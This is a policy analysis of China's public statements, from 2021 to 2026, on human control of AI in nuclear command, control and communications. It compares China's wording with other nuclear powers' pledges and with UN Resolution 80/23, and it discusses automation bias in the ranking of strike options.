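# China's Silence on AI in Nuclear Warning, Targeting and Planning

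## The work before a nuclear launch decision, and where AI enters it

In November 2024, Presidents Xi Jinping of China and Joe Biden of the United States met in Peru and affirmed that human beings must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This affirmation, the Lima statement, covers only that decision. Before anyone can make it, a state has to watch for attacks, choose targets, keep missiles and crews ready, and draft the strike options its leaders will choose from. Artificial intelligence (AI) could be used in all of this earlier work, and China has made no comparable public commitment about its use there.

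Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) covers the people, sensors, computers and links a state uses to warn of attack, plan, decide and send nuclear orders. The launch decision is the choice by a state's authorised leaders to use nuclear weapons. Pre-launch functions are the tasks that inform or prepare that choice: intelligence, warning, targeting, planning, the drafting of options and the management of forces.

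*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) describes a launch decision as the end of a long process that runs through many connected systems. Leaders might have weeks to decide in some crises, but only minutes if they mean to fire before incoming missiles land. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, welcomes the understanding between Biden and Xi but thinks it overshadows a harder problem, which is that AI elsewhere in the process may give leaders false confidence in what they believe they know.

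### Five functions

Saalman (2026) surveyed Chinese official texts in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* and found few operational details of China's NC3. The clearest public breakdown of NC3 work is in *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters. The chapter divides the work into force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. Any nuclear-armed state has to do these five jobs, though on very different scales. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) estimates that the American network has 250 separate systems. According to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, China's network is much simpler, and China can install new technology faster because it has no Cold War hardware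 to refit.

Force management means assigning, training, moving, maintaining and supplying nuclear forces. It uses maintenance records, crew rosters and launcher positions to keep forces at a known level of readiness and to track which weapons leaders could use at any given time. Saltini and colleagues list automated status reporting, which tracks readiness without anyone polling the units by hand, among the tasks that modern systems already perform. AI could also predict which launcher is about to break down, or suggest where to send a mobile missile. This work is mostly routine, but planners rely on its readiness figures, so an error can change which strikes look feasible.

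Planning turns political guidance, intelligence about targets and data about weapons into plans that forces can carry out. In the American procedure, commands nominate and vet targets, and the Defense Intelligence Agency then works out how well each would withstand a nuclear explosion. Planners match weapons to targets, a step they call weaponeering, and finally check the result against the forces available, their alert levels and their flight times. The core of the calculation is two lines of multiplication:

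probability of arrival = weapon reliability × prelaunch survivability × probability of penetrating defences

damage expectancy = probability of arrival × probability of damage

Prelaunch survivability is the chance that the weapon survives an enemy strike before it is launched. The probability of damage is the chance of at least the specified destruction, given that the weapon arrives and detonates. In an invented example with reliability at 0.9, survivability at 0.8, penetration at 0.9 and damage at 0.9, the probability of arrival is 0.648 and damage expectancy is about 0.58. If image-recognition software then tagged new satellite pictures as evidence that the enemy had found the launchers, and planners cut survivability to 0.4, damage expectancy would drop to about 0.29. A plan that had looked adequate no longer would, although the weapon and the target had not changed.

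AI could also help with option generation, the drafting and ranking of the nuclear responses that staff put before leaders. American planners already speak of "adaptive" nuclear planning, which supplements strikes prepared in advance with options fitted to an unfolding crisis. Saltini and colleagues expect AI tools to generate, evaluate and re-rank such options continuously as intelligence arrives, adjusting both the targets and the support plans.

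Situation monitoring uses radar tracks, infrared satellite images, commanders' reports, secret intelligence and open sources to judge where forces are and whether an attack is under way. For missile warning, the Department of Defense sets out four steps. Sensors detect an event, analysts and computers correlate it with other data, operators confirm by voice with the sensor sites that the warning is valid, and a commander assesses how likely it is that an attack is in progress. The department looks for two independent sources that work on different physical principles, typically an infrared satellite and a radar, so that a fault in one is not mistaken for an attack.

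Classification is the obvious job for AI at this stage. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study of the modernisation of American NC3, mentions work on telling real threats from space debris and reflected sunlight. He thinks well-designed AI could make warning data clearer, which would give more people more time to confer. But any classifier needs a threshold, and whoever sets it has to choose between more false alarms and more missed attacks. The US military has made that choice for attacks within a region. The Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3* (2026), which summarises a redacted warning instruction, describes a doctrine that accepts possible false warnings to gain time to raise the alert. Also, if one model merges the satellite and radar data before a person looks at either, the two sources are no longer fully independent.

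In the doctrinal sense, decision-making includes the assessment, review and consultation that take place when leaders consider using or moving nuclear weapons, and the launch decision is only the last step. Leaders work from the warning assessment and the drafted options, and then give an order or refuse to give one. In the United States, this happens in a series of conferences over secure links, in which advisers brief the president on the chances of success and the diplomatic and legal consequences. Hays gives the warning time for an intercontinental attack as perhaps 15 to 30 minutes, and only minutes for missiles fired from submarines or from within the region. A decision-support system, meaning software that sorts information, estimates or recommends but leaves the formal choice to a person, could simulate an adversary's reactions, estimate the risk of escalation or suggest an option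 that the participants had not considered.

Force direction comes after the launch decision. Staff turn the leader's choice into an authenticated message and send it to the crews by several routes. They can also order forces to stop. AI could route messages around jamming or damage faster than operators could. The fear that a machine will launch missiles by itself mainly concerns this function, and a promise of human control over the decision addresses that fear fairly directly.

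Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, warn that these functions look separate on paper but will blur together in a crisis, because a new detection changes the estimate of the threat, which changes the priority of targets, which changes the options. An error at the start therefore carries through to the options. Some errors will start outside NC3. Shanahan points to AI in conventional intelligence, surveillance and planning software, whose output reaches nuclear staffs indirectly, so leaders may not know that AI has shaped the information they see.

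Analysts disagree about how much of this already exists. In July 2025 Saltini and colleagues thought it highly likely that the United States was already integrating advanced AI into NC3. Two months later Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems, though he thought it almost certain that AI would spread into neighbouring systems. Saltini and colleagues based their view partly on agreements between AI companies and American nuclear laboratories, but those agreements cover research and risk testing, not command operations. Hays reported in January 2026 that US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, had begun exploring AI, but that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to use it at critical decision points. Most of the uses above are therefore best read as things AI could do, and in some cases probably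 does already.

### Forty options, three on the table

In an invented example, a country's sensors report a nuclear explosion at one of its missile bases. Planning software finds 40 responses that the surviving forces could carry out, ranging from a large nuclear strike to holding fire for an hour while analysts check the data. It scores all 40 and sends the top three to the national leader, who reads them, questions the generals, rejects two and orders the other.

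No machine gave an order, and the leader could have refused all three options. By any ordinary reading, a human controlled the decision to use nuclear weapons, and a state that had promised such control would have kept its promise. But the leader never saw the other 37 options. If holding fire for an hour ranked fourth, a leader who wanted to wait would not have found that option on the list, though nobody had overruled them. Engineers and staff officers had in effect settled what the list would contain when they fixed the scoring rule months earlier, without knowing what crisis it would be used in.

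A list can be skewed this way without malice or a software fault. Under the American damage formula, a missile that stays in place while enemy warheads may still be on the way has a lower prelaunch survivability than one fired at once. A program that sorted by damage expectancy alone would therefore always rank options that delay launch lower.

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it, makes the effect stronger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of research on AI risks, describes two forms of the error, first documented in settings such as aviation and the monitoring of automated tasks. People overlook problems that the system fails to flag, and they act on its incorrect advice. In the example, the first would keep the generals from asking what the software had left out, and the second would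 draw the leader towards whichever option was at the top.

Nobody has tested for this bias in a head of state during a nuclear crisis. According to the survey, which also covers AI-assisted decisions such as medical diagnosis, the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how far people must answer for the outcome. That accountability might help protect a leader from the bias, since few people are responsible for decisions with greater consequences. Shanahan expects the opposite, because he thinks people over-trust machines under time pressure, ambiguity and extreme stress. Hays offers a real case of compressed decision time, in which the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 in 1988. The case is a warning about speed and automated systems rather than about modern AI.

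AI can make discarded strike options harder to recover, though the filtering itself is not a new danger. Staff officers were cutting long lists to short ones well before they had software to help. American presidents have long chosen from a library of strikes that planners prepared in advance, and no president could read every variant in a quarter of an hour. AI might even lengthen the list by finding options that a tired staff would miss. When staff do the filtering, a leader can ask a general what they dropped and why, and a general who took part in the work can answer. If a model ranked the options and its reasons are opaque, the general may have only the score to report.

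### In the loop, on the loop, in control

Three easily confused phrases recur in official statements and in the commentary on them. A human is *in the loop* when the process stops until a person acts, and *on the loop* when the process runs by itself while a person watches and can interrupt it. *Human control* is the broadest phrase, and states have no agreed definition of it. It may mean either of the other two, or only that some person bears responsibility.

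If a human were in the loop when software filtered the 40 options, a planner would have to approve each deletion before the list reached the leader. With a human on the loop, the software would send its three options unless a planner stepped in to restore one. A third possibility is that nobody would review the deletions. All three arrangements are compatible with human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, because the leader still makes the final choice. Even the strictest arrangement can involve little scrutiny, since a planner with five minutes to approve 37 deletions has about eight seconds for each.

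It therefore matters which steps a pledge of human control covers. In March 2025 testimony that Hays quotes, General Anthony Cotton, then commander of US Strategic Command, told the Senate that the United States would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions. The word "informing" extends the pledge to pre-launch functions, whereas the Lima wording mentions only the decision itself. Cotton's quoted wording still leaves open which actions are critical.

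Saalman finds that what China means by human control remains unclear. She also notes that American officials speak of human control for nuclear decisions but of "human judgement" over the use of force with conventional weapons. That distinction is hard to apply to dual-capable systems, which can carry nuclear or conventional warheads or serve both kinds of forces. For example, it isn't obvious which standard applies to a radar that watches for both kinds of attack, or to a program that sorts targets for both kinds of missile.

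### Who decides in China, and on what condition

The Central Military Commission, China's highest military decision-making body, has authority over the country's nuclear weapons and is chaired by Xi. According to *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* (Cunningham, 2019), the Commission has commanded the land-based missile force directly since 1967, whereas it commands the other services of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) through regional headquarters. The missile force has been called the PLA Rocket Force since 2016. On paper, orders pass from the Commission to Rocket Force headquarters, then to a missile base, a battalion and a launch company.

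China built an automated command network for its missile units around the turn of the century, and Cunningham writes that it allows the top leadership to skip levels of command. ("Automated" here means that computers pass on commands, combine intelligence and monitor launches. It does not imply AI in the current sense.) A 2024 study for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, an American research body, judged that in a nuclear campaign command would most likely run from the Commission straight to the launch units, bypassing the joint command that would direct a conventional campaign. According to the same study, which Saalman cites on both points, warning information is collected and analysed by joint theatre command posts, which serve the regional commands. Both points are outside inferences about a secretive system. If they are right, launch orders travel down a short path reserved for nuclear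 use, while warning information travels up a longer path, part of which is shared with conventional forces.

In 2019, Cunningham took China's peacetime handling of its warheads as a sign that it cared more about preventing an unauthorised launch than about firing quickly. She found that the Rocket Force kept warheads apart from its missiles, in a central depot under a mountain in Shaanxi province. The warheads could go out to the units only when the Commission and the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, ordered a higher alert.

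The policy behind these arrangements is no first use, China's declared commitment never to use nuclear weapons first. China adopted it in 1964, when it tested its first nuclear device, and restated it in two white papers in 2025. *Nuclear Policies of NWSs* (2026), a briefing-book chapter on the nuclear-weapon states, includes text in which China couples the policy with "a nuclear strategy of self-defense".

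The work before a launch decision still matters under China's no-first-use policy. A state that only retaliates is under less pressure to hurry, but its decision depends on whether someone has already attacked it with nuclear weapons. Cunningham lists the ability to determine this among the first things a retaliatory posture required of China's NC3, and the PLA began building a system to detect nuclear explosions in 1974. Under China's policy, its leaders may choose to launch only if the people and machines that monitor for a nuclear attack find that one has occurred.

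## What China has said about human control, 2021 to 2026

Since 2021 China has called for human control of weapon systems, of the decision to use nuclear weapons and, most recently, of AI in general. Its main statements do not name warning networks, targeting programs or lists of strike options among the things people must control. China used specific language only once, at Lima in November 2024, and within five months its diplomats had returned to an older, vaguer formula.

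### The 2021 formula

The formula dates from a 2021 paper by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications*. China submitted it to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons with indiscriminate or needlessly cruel effects. China wrote that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control" and that countries should make efforts to ensure "human suspension at any time". A person who can suspend a system is on the loop, while the looser demand for human control would allow a person to be either in the loop or on it.

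China did not define "relevant", and the paper never uses the word "nuclear". That omission shows little, because the conference dealt with conventional weapons. A nuclear missile is a weapon system in any ordinary sense, so the sentence would cover its launch if China counts the missile as relevant. The sentence less clearly covers the work that comes before a launch, because few people would call a satellite that looks for missile plumes a weapon system, or a program that matches warheads to targets. Usage varies, though. The American equipment that Saalman lists includes an "NC3 weapon system", designated AN/USQ-225, so an American officer could take the Chinese phrase to include the command network itself. China has given no sign that it reads the phrase that way.

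Other passages in the position paper come closer to addressing pre-launch functions. China asked countries to keep military AI from deepening "strategic miscalculation" and from damaging strategic stability, a term usually applied to relations in which nuclear powers have little reason to strike first. If a warning model mistook a satellite launch for an attack, that would clearly be a strategic miscalculation. China also asked countries to avoid the "premature use of technologies that may cause serious consequences" and to treat people as ultimately responsible. But it addressed these requests to all countries and specified no function, threshold or test, so nobody could show that a particular radar or planning tool breached the paper.

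China continued to raise the subject in the same forum, where the debate was about autonomous weapons. China (2022) opened a working paper on lethal autonomous weapons with a section on regulating military AI. According to Saalman, China argued in 2024 that if states are to classify some autonomous weapons as unacceptable, they need a legal instrument to prohibit those weapons and measures to reduce the risks of the acceptable ones. These positions concern machines that might attack without a person involved, so they have little bearing on decision-support systems.

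In October 2023 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the Global AI Governance Initiative, which covers subjects from terrorist misuse of AI to the equal right of all countries to develop it. In its sentence on military AI, the initiative calls on all countries, "especially major countries", to take a "prudent and responsible attitude" to research, development and use. That sentence does not call for human control or mention any military function. On nuclear warning, targeting and planning, the initiative added nothing to the 2021 paper.

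### Lima

In the summer of 2024, American officials complained that China would not promise to leave nuclear launch decisions to people. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) reported the White House's account of the refusal and quoted Tarun Chhabra, director of technology at the US National Security Council. He said that the United States did not want autonomous systems "getting near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon", and that every country should agree to this. His quoted remarks do not mention China, and the claim that China refused comes from the American side. In a milder account, experts told GZERO that China had signalled at the UN that nuclear weapons should never be used and that powerful weapons should stay under human control, but had avoided any direct official statement about AI and nuclear launch.

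That September China also declined to endorse a summit text in Seoul that contained such a pledge. Two months later, in Lima, Xi accepted a version of it from Biden. The two governments had held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May, and Saalman traces the Lima pledge to those talks. Progress between the two meetings was apparently difficult, since GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes months of reported Chinese resistance to any nuclear arms talks before the two presidents met.

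According to the White House readout, the two leaders affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to ...". The word "maintain" implies that both countries already had such control, so on its face the sentence required neither to change anything. In a separate sentence, the leaders stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI and to develop it in a "prudent and responsible manner". If the readout covers warning and targeting software at all, it does so through this broad caution about military technology rather than the narrow statement about nuclear use.

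NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters the agreement was an important first step by the two nuclear powers in dealing with a long-term strategic risk. It adds that China had never made the statement before. Some press accounts made the agreement sound broader than the sentence the White House published. Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) described it as a promise not to turn over control of the weapons to AI programmes, which a reader could easily take to include the computers that track, ready and target them.

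China repeated the nuclear sentence in its own accounts of the meeting, for both domestic and foreign readers. Han and Yang's Chinese readout for the state news agency Xinhua used the words 由人类控制核武器使用的决定 (humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons). *Xi meets Biden in Lima* (2024), an English text from China's Ministry of Commerce, matches the American wording almost exactly. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), a short item on the State Council's website, is blunter, stating that humans "instead of AI" should control the decision.

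The Chinese phrase is slightly ambiguous. Because its word for "decision" comes at the end, the grammar allows it to mean either that the two countries uphold human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons or that they uphold a decision that humans control nuclear use. China's official English version uses the first meaning, which is the natural one in context, and neither meaning covers warning or targeting.

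A larger difference is that neither Xinhua's Chinese readout nor its English one contains the American sentence about prudent and responsible development of military AI. This is odd, because China had itself used the phrase "prudent and responsible" in 2021 and 2023, so its diplomats are unlikely to have objected to the wording. The omission matters here because that sentence was the only part of the American readout broad enough to cover pre-launch functions. It may have been a drafting accident. Nearly two years later, China's state broadcaster told viewers in CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI "拐点"？* (2026) that the presidents had affirmed both points at Lima, the human decision on nuclear use and a prudent approach to military AI. A television summary does not commit the government, but it makes it less likely that China had rejected the second point.

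### The formula returns

In April 2025 China answered a request from the UN General Assembly for views on military AI. Its reply, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), returned to saying that "relevant weapon systems" "must be under human control". In reviewing its record, China cited the 2021 paper and the 2023 initiative but not its Lima statement, which was its most recent and most specific on the subject. It also omitted the 2021 wording about suspending a system at any time.

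Two proposals in the reply could in principle affect the work before a launch decision. China suggested a system for testing and assessing AI by level of risk, with closer management of the riskier uses, and it asked countries to avoid "misunderstandings and miscalculations". Software used to detect a nuclear attack would rank near the top of any sensible scale of risk, but China published no scale with the proposal and gave no examples of the uses it would cover.

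China's *中国根据联大第79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, the original of the April 2025 reply, uses the formula 确保由人控制相关武器系统, literally "ensure that people control relevant weapon systems". The Lima phrase uses the same verb for control and the same construction for who exercises it. The two are nearly the same sentence in Chinese with different objects, although in English they look like different kinds of promise, one about systems being "under" control and the other about maintaining control "over" a decision. In April 2025 China had the specific object from Lima available but returned to the general one, "relevant weapon systems".

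China issued a white paper on national security the next month. According to Saalman, the paper said that China keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum level its security requires, and reported a ban on exporting civilian drones for military purposes. She cites no passage in it about human control.

China made its fullest statement in November 2025, in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025), its first white paper on arms control in 20 years. In *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, Rust (2025) thought it would disappoint people who wanted detail about China's arsenal and strategic thinking, though he added that such detail was never likely.

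However, the white paper is more specific about nuclear forces than its predecessor in May. China wrote that it was improving "strategic early warning, command and control, missile penetration, and rapid response", along with the survivability of its forces. Early warning is a pre-launch function, and command and control includes several. Rapid response presumably means responding sooner after a warning, which leaves people less time to question a computer's output. China also described strict laws and technical safeguards for storing, transporting and training with nuclear weapons, all of which fall under force management. It said that units act only on the orders of the Central Military Commission. None of these passages mentions AI.

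The white paper discusses AI separately, in the next chapter, after outer space and cybersecurity. There China called for "human primacy", which Saalman identifies as a new term in its official English. China wrote that people must bear ultimate responsibility and that states must ensure that "all relevant weapons systems are under human control to prevent unauthorized actions". China had not given this reason for human control in 2021 or in April 2025. The reason is narrow because it concerns weapons that do something nobody ordered, which was not the problem in the invented case of the 40 strike options.

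The white paper's opening chapter connects AI with nuclear danger. It lists military AI among the developments that challenge global strategic stability, in the same paragraph as the nuclear policies of "a certain country", evidently the United States. The paper does not connect AI with China's own nuclear forces. It also does not mention Lima in either the nuclear or the AI part, although it lists older joint statements, including a 1998 declaration that China and the United States would not aim nuclear weapons at each other and the 2022 statement by five nuclear powers that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

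The wording differs too. China makes firm promises about its own conduct when it "unconditionally undertakes" not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none, and when it writes that it "does not and will not" join an AI arms race. Its sentence on human control states a principle for everyone, that "it is essential" for weapons to be under human control, but does not say what China itself will do.

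Saalman takes the return to the general wording as a sign that China's position is ambiguous and could change. That seems right about the wording, but it would be a mistake to read the white paper as withdrawing the Lima statement. A general rule about weapon systems is compatible with a specific rule about nuclear use, and CCTV was still repeating the Lima sentence in October 2026. China has left the pledge in place without writing it into its standing policy documents. The difference between the two wordings matters little for pre-launch functions, because neither covers them by name.

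### Washington, New York and Shenzhen

Xi brought up human control again on a visit to the White House in September 2026. *'Under human control'* (2026), in The Business Times, reported that he urged safeguards on AI while President Donald Trump resisted curbs. According to CCTV, the two sides agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next session in November, and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Kevin Rudd of the Asia Society, an American think tank, said he understood the channel was already running.

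The same broadcast described an American accident reported by CNN. According to CNN, an intelligence analyst used a chatbot that misidentified a merchant ship's cargo, and US forces took the ship to be carrying nuclear material. They were preparing to board it when officers rechecked the report and discovered that AI had helped to write it. The error occurred in intelligence work, well before any decision to use force, and the same kind of error could mislead a nuclear staff. Chinese state television evidently thought the danger worth explaining to viewers, but its segment on military AI discussed American systems and no Chinese ones.

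On 8 October Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, addressed the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, in New York. China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026) quotes him as saying that "relevant weapons systems must remain under human control". He placed this under the principles of human control, responsible use, differentiated regulation and inclusive consultation. The key words had barely changed since the position paper almost five years earlier. Sun also criticised American nuclear policy and defended the treaties on non-proliferation and nuclear testing, but in China Daily's account he kept nuclear weapons and military AI separate, as the white paper had.

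Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the two governments gave different accounts of what they had agreed about AI. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, Xinhua's readout (Yang and Wang 2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks, and ensure that AI stays 始终处于人类控制之下, "always under human control". The sentence does not mention armed forces or nuclear weapons, and it closes a paragraph that also covers Taiwan, trade, drugs and telephone fraud. Xinhua attributes it to Xi alone, and reports that Trump mentioned "super intelligence" only as a field for cooperation, alongside farm products and energy.

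The readout then records that both sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". In the readout, that phrase is the two presidents' name for relations between their countries as a whole, though it might sound like nuclear arms control. Xinhua does not connect the plan with nuclear forces or with AI.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, gave the other account on American television the next day. He referred to AI as "SI", short for "super intelligence", the term Trump had ordered his government in September to use. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview, he said that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed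 that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026).

These commitments differ in scope. A rule about *any* military decision would go well beyond Lima, and might cover a program that classifies a radar track as a missile or drops a strike option from a list, if those count as decisions. A rule about launching major operations would apply at roughly the same point as Lima, but would add conventional attacks. Bessent's verb is also weaker than the Lima wording, because a planner who rushes through a list of deleted options is involved in the deletions but has little control over them.

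Little written evidence shows which version is right. Voice of America (November 2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* that the agreement Bessent described appeared in no written statement released after the talks. China wrote only one sentence, about AI in general. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Bessent may well have been describing something the presidents said to each other. But he was listing the achievements of his president's trip in an interview, and he described the agreement in three ways that differed in scope. His account is reasonable evidence that the subject came up, but it doesn't reliably show what China accepted.

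China's own Shenzhen sentence, read literally, is its broadest statement on human control, since AI that is always under human control would be under control in a warning centre and a planning staff as much as anywhere else. It is also the least definite, because it sets no standard for any of those places and China presented it as advice about AI safety.

### Statements against functions

In the table, "named" marks a function that China expressly tied to human control. "General" marks a function that a broader phrase covers on an ordinary reading. An empty cell means that nothing was found in public sources, though China may have unpublished internal rules. The row for May 2025 relies on Saalman's account of the white paper. The table leaves out China's working paper of July 2022, its First Committee statement of October 2025 and its statements at the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear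 Non-Proliferation Treaty, so nothing can be inferred from it about their content.

| Chinese statement | Intelligence and warning | Targeting and planning | Option generation | Force management | Launch decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021, position paper | | | | | General ("relevant weapon systems") |
| October 2023, Global AI Governance Initiative | | | | | |
| November 2024, Lima statement | | | | | Named |
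| April 2025, submission to the UN | | | | | General ("relevant weapon systems") |
| May 2025, white paper on national security | | | | | |
| November 2025, white paper on arms control | Early warning listed as a capability, with no rule on AI | | | Safety rules for storage, transport and training, with none on AI | General ("all relevant weapons systems") |
| October 2026, First Committee | | | | | General ("relevant weapons systems") |
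| November 2026, Shenzhen, Chinese readout | General (all AI) | General (all AI) | General (all AI) | General (all AI) | General (all AI) |

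## How China has voted, and what other nuclear powers have pledged

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. When the UN General Assembly took up AI in nuclear command in late 2025, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep people in control of the work that informs a launch decision. All three then voted against the resolution under debate, while China abstained. Governments have worded such promises in three ways, which cover different amounts of the work before a launch.

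### Three widths of pledge

The Lima wording, human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", is the narrowest. It covers nothing before the leader's choice, so the government in the hypothetical case of the 40 strike options would comply with it.

The second formula dates from 2022, when the United States, Britain and France pledged to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use. On any reading, "informing" covers a commander's judgement that an attack is under way and the drafting of options. "Executing" also covers the work of staff who turn the decision into an order and transmit it. The weak point is the word "critical", which each government interprets for itself. For example, software that predicts when a launcher will break down can affect the choice of strikes, but a planner could reasonably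 class its use as routine maintenance rather than a critical action.

The widest formula is in Resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly demanded that states maintain "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons (NC3), including any that use AI. Under the US Department of Defense's breakdown of NC3, this covers all five functions, whether or not a particular action is critical. But the Assembly did not define these systems, so a government could argue that a spy satellite, or a radar that mainly serves conventional forces, is not among them. Although the text uses the verb "demands", the resolution is not legally binding.

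The UN wording covers more systems than the 2022 wording, but the 2022 wording may require more human involvement at each important step. Deleting a strike option is arguably an action critical to informing the decision, so the 2022 wording would require a person to be involved in the deletion itself. The UN wording might be satisfied if an officer oversaw the planning software as a whole and could switch it off, even if the officer never looked at the 37 options it dropped.

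The table applies each formula to the functions on an ordinary reading.

| Formula | Intelligence and warning | Targeting and planning | Option generation | Force management | Launch decision | Sending the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, 2024 | No | No | No | No | Yes | Only in that a human decision must come first |
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Yes, where critical | Yes, where critical | Yes | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
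| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | Yes, for systems that count as NC3 | Yes, for systems that count as NC3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of the three clearly covers the conventional intelligence software that worries Shanahan.

### The summit texts

The 2022 wording has spread beyond the three governments that wrote it. The international summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in 2023, issue non-binding texts. The Blueprint for Action from the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, used similar language about informing and executing nuclear decisions. The United States, Britain and France endorsed the Blueprint, but China did not. China had joined the much more general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague, so it was not boycotting the process.

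China's refusal in Seoul is the closest it has come to publicly rejecting a pledge on pre-launch functions. Two months later Xi accepted the Lima sentence, which leaves those functions out. The sequence suggests that the word "informing" may have been an obstacle, but it is weak evidence because the Blueprint covered much besides nuclear weapons, and China could have declined it over any of its paragraphs. The settings also differed. In Seoul, China would have joined a long list of endorsers at a meeting hosted by an American ally, whereas in Lima it could make a joint statement with the American president.

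China again declined to sign the declaration at the third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, and this time the United States declined too. According to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, China sent a delegation led by Li Chijiang, deputy head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, who set out a Chinese concept of "human-centered military artificial intelligence". The American refusal makes the Chinese one harder to interpret. The United States had restated its own broad nuclear pledge only a few months earlier, so a state can evidently reject a REAIM text without rejecting human control over the work before a launch.

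### China's abstention in New York

Mexico led the effort that produced Resolution 80/23, and Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta also sponsored the draft. Mexico's delegate introduced it on 30 October 2025 and said that consultations had begun in July and that the draft created no new mechanism and cost nothing, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

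The sponsors had already softened the text to attract support. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Egypt regretted that the draft had become much less ambitious and complained that the nuclear-weapon states still would not support it. Switzerland, which also voted in favour, praised Mexico for narrowing the text but thought it still failed to address what human control means for nuclear weapons in particular.

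The First Committee approved the draft on 31 October by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. Six of the world's nine nuclear-armed states were among them. China abstained, as India and Pakistan had done in the committee.

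China abstained on a resolution that quoted its own words. In the preamble, the Assembly took note of the affirmation by China and the United States at Lima and urged other states to make "similar explicit declarations". It also quoted the wider phrase about informing and executing decisions, but credited it only to France and Britain, although the United States had made the wider promise as well.

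The operative paragraphs go further than the preamble. In the second, the Assembly urged nuclear-weapon states to publish, if they had not already, policies and doctrines "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. It also urged them to affirm that such systems would not start a decision on nuclear use by themselves. The request clearly applied to China, since neither of its 2025 white papers does this. However, the paragraph has a large escape clause, because it asks states to report on their measures voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security".

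*Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a record kept by the disarmament monitoring group Reaching Critical Will, lists China among the delegations that explained their votes on the draft. It names the speakers but does not give their reasons.

On 30 October, speaking to the committee about a different draft, a Japanese text on nuclear disarmament, China complained that some countries wanted to turn nuclear transparency measures into uniform standards. It argued that states differ in the size of their forces, their policies and their security, and that each should choose its own measures voluntarily. China would likely raise the same objection to a request to publish doctrine on AI in nuclear command, although the escape clause in Mexico's draft had allowed for it.

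China is evidently willing to vote against a nuclear text it dislikes, but it chose the milder response of abstaining on this one. In the same session, it voted against the Japanese text and, according to Reaching Critical Will, was among the states that asked for votes on it. It also abstained on a resolution about lethal autonomous weapons, which passed by 164 to 6 with only seven abstentions. It presumably voted for a general resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 to 5, since the United Nations lists it neither among the opponents nor among the five abstainers. China's abstention on the resolution on AI and nuclear weapons was one of 44, which included Japan's in the committee.

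The Assembly placed the subject on the provisional agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026. In a separate vote on the paragraph containing that decision, 104 states voted in favour, 8 voted against and 44 abstained.

### Why states with a wider pledge voted no

The United States, Britain and France opposed the resolution even though its demand for human control resembled their own pledge. In their joint *Explanation of vote* (2025), they gave one reason, that the resolution did not "sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. In the next sentence they repeated the 2022 pledge almost word for word, this time in all three names.

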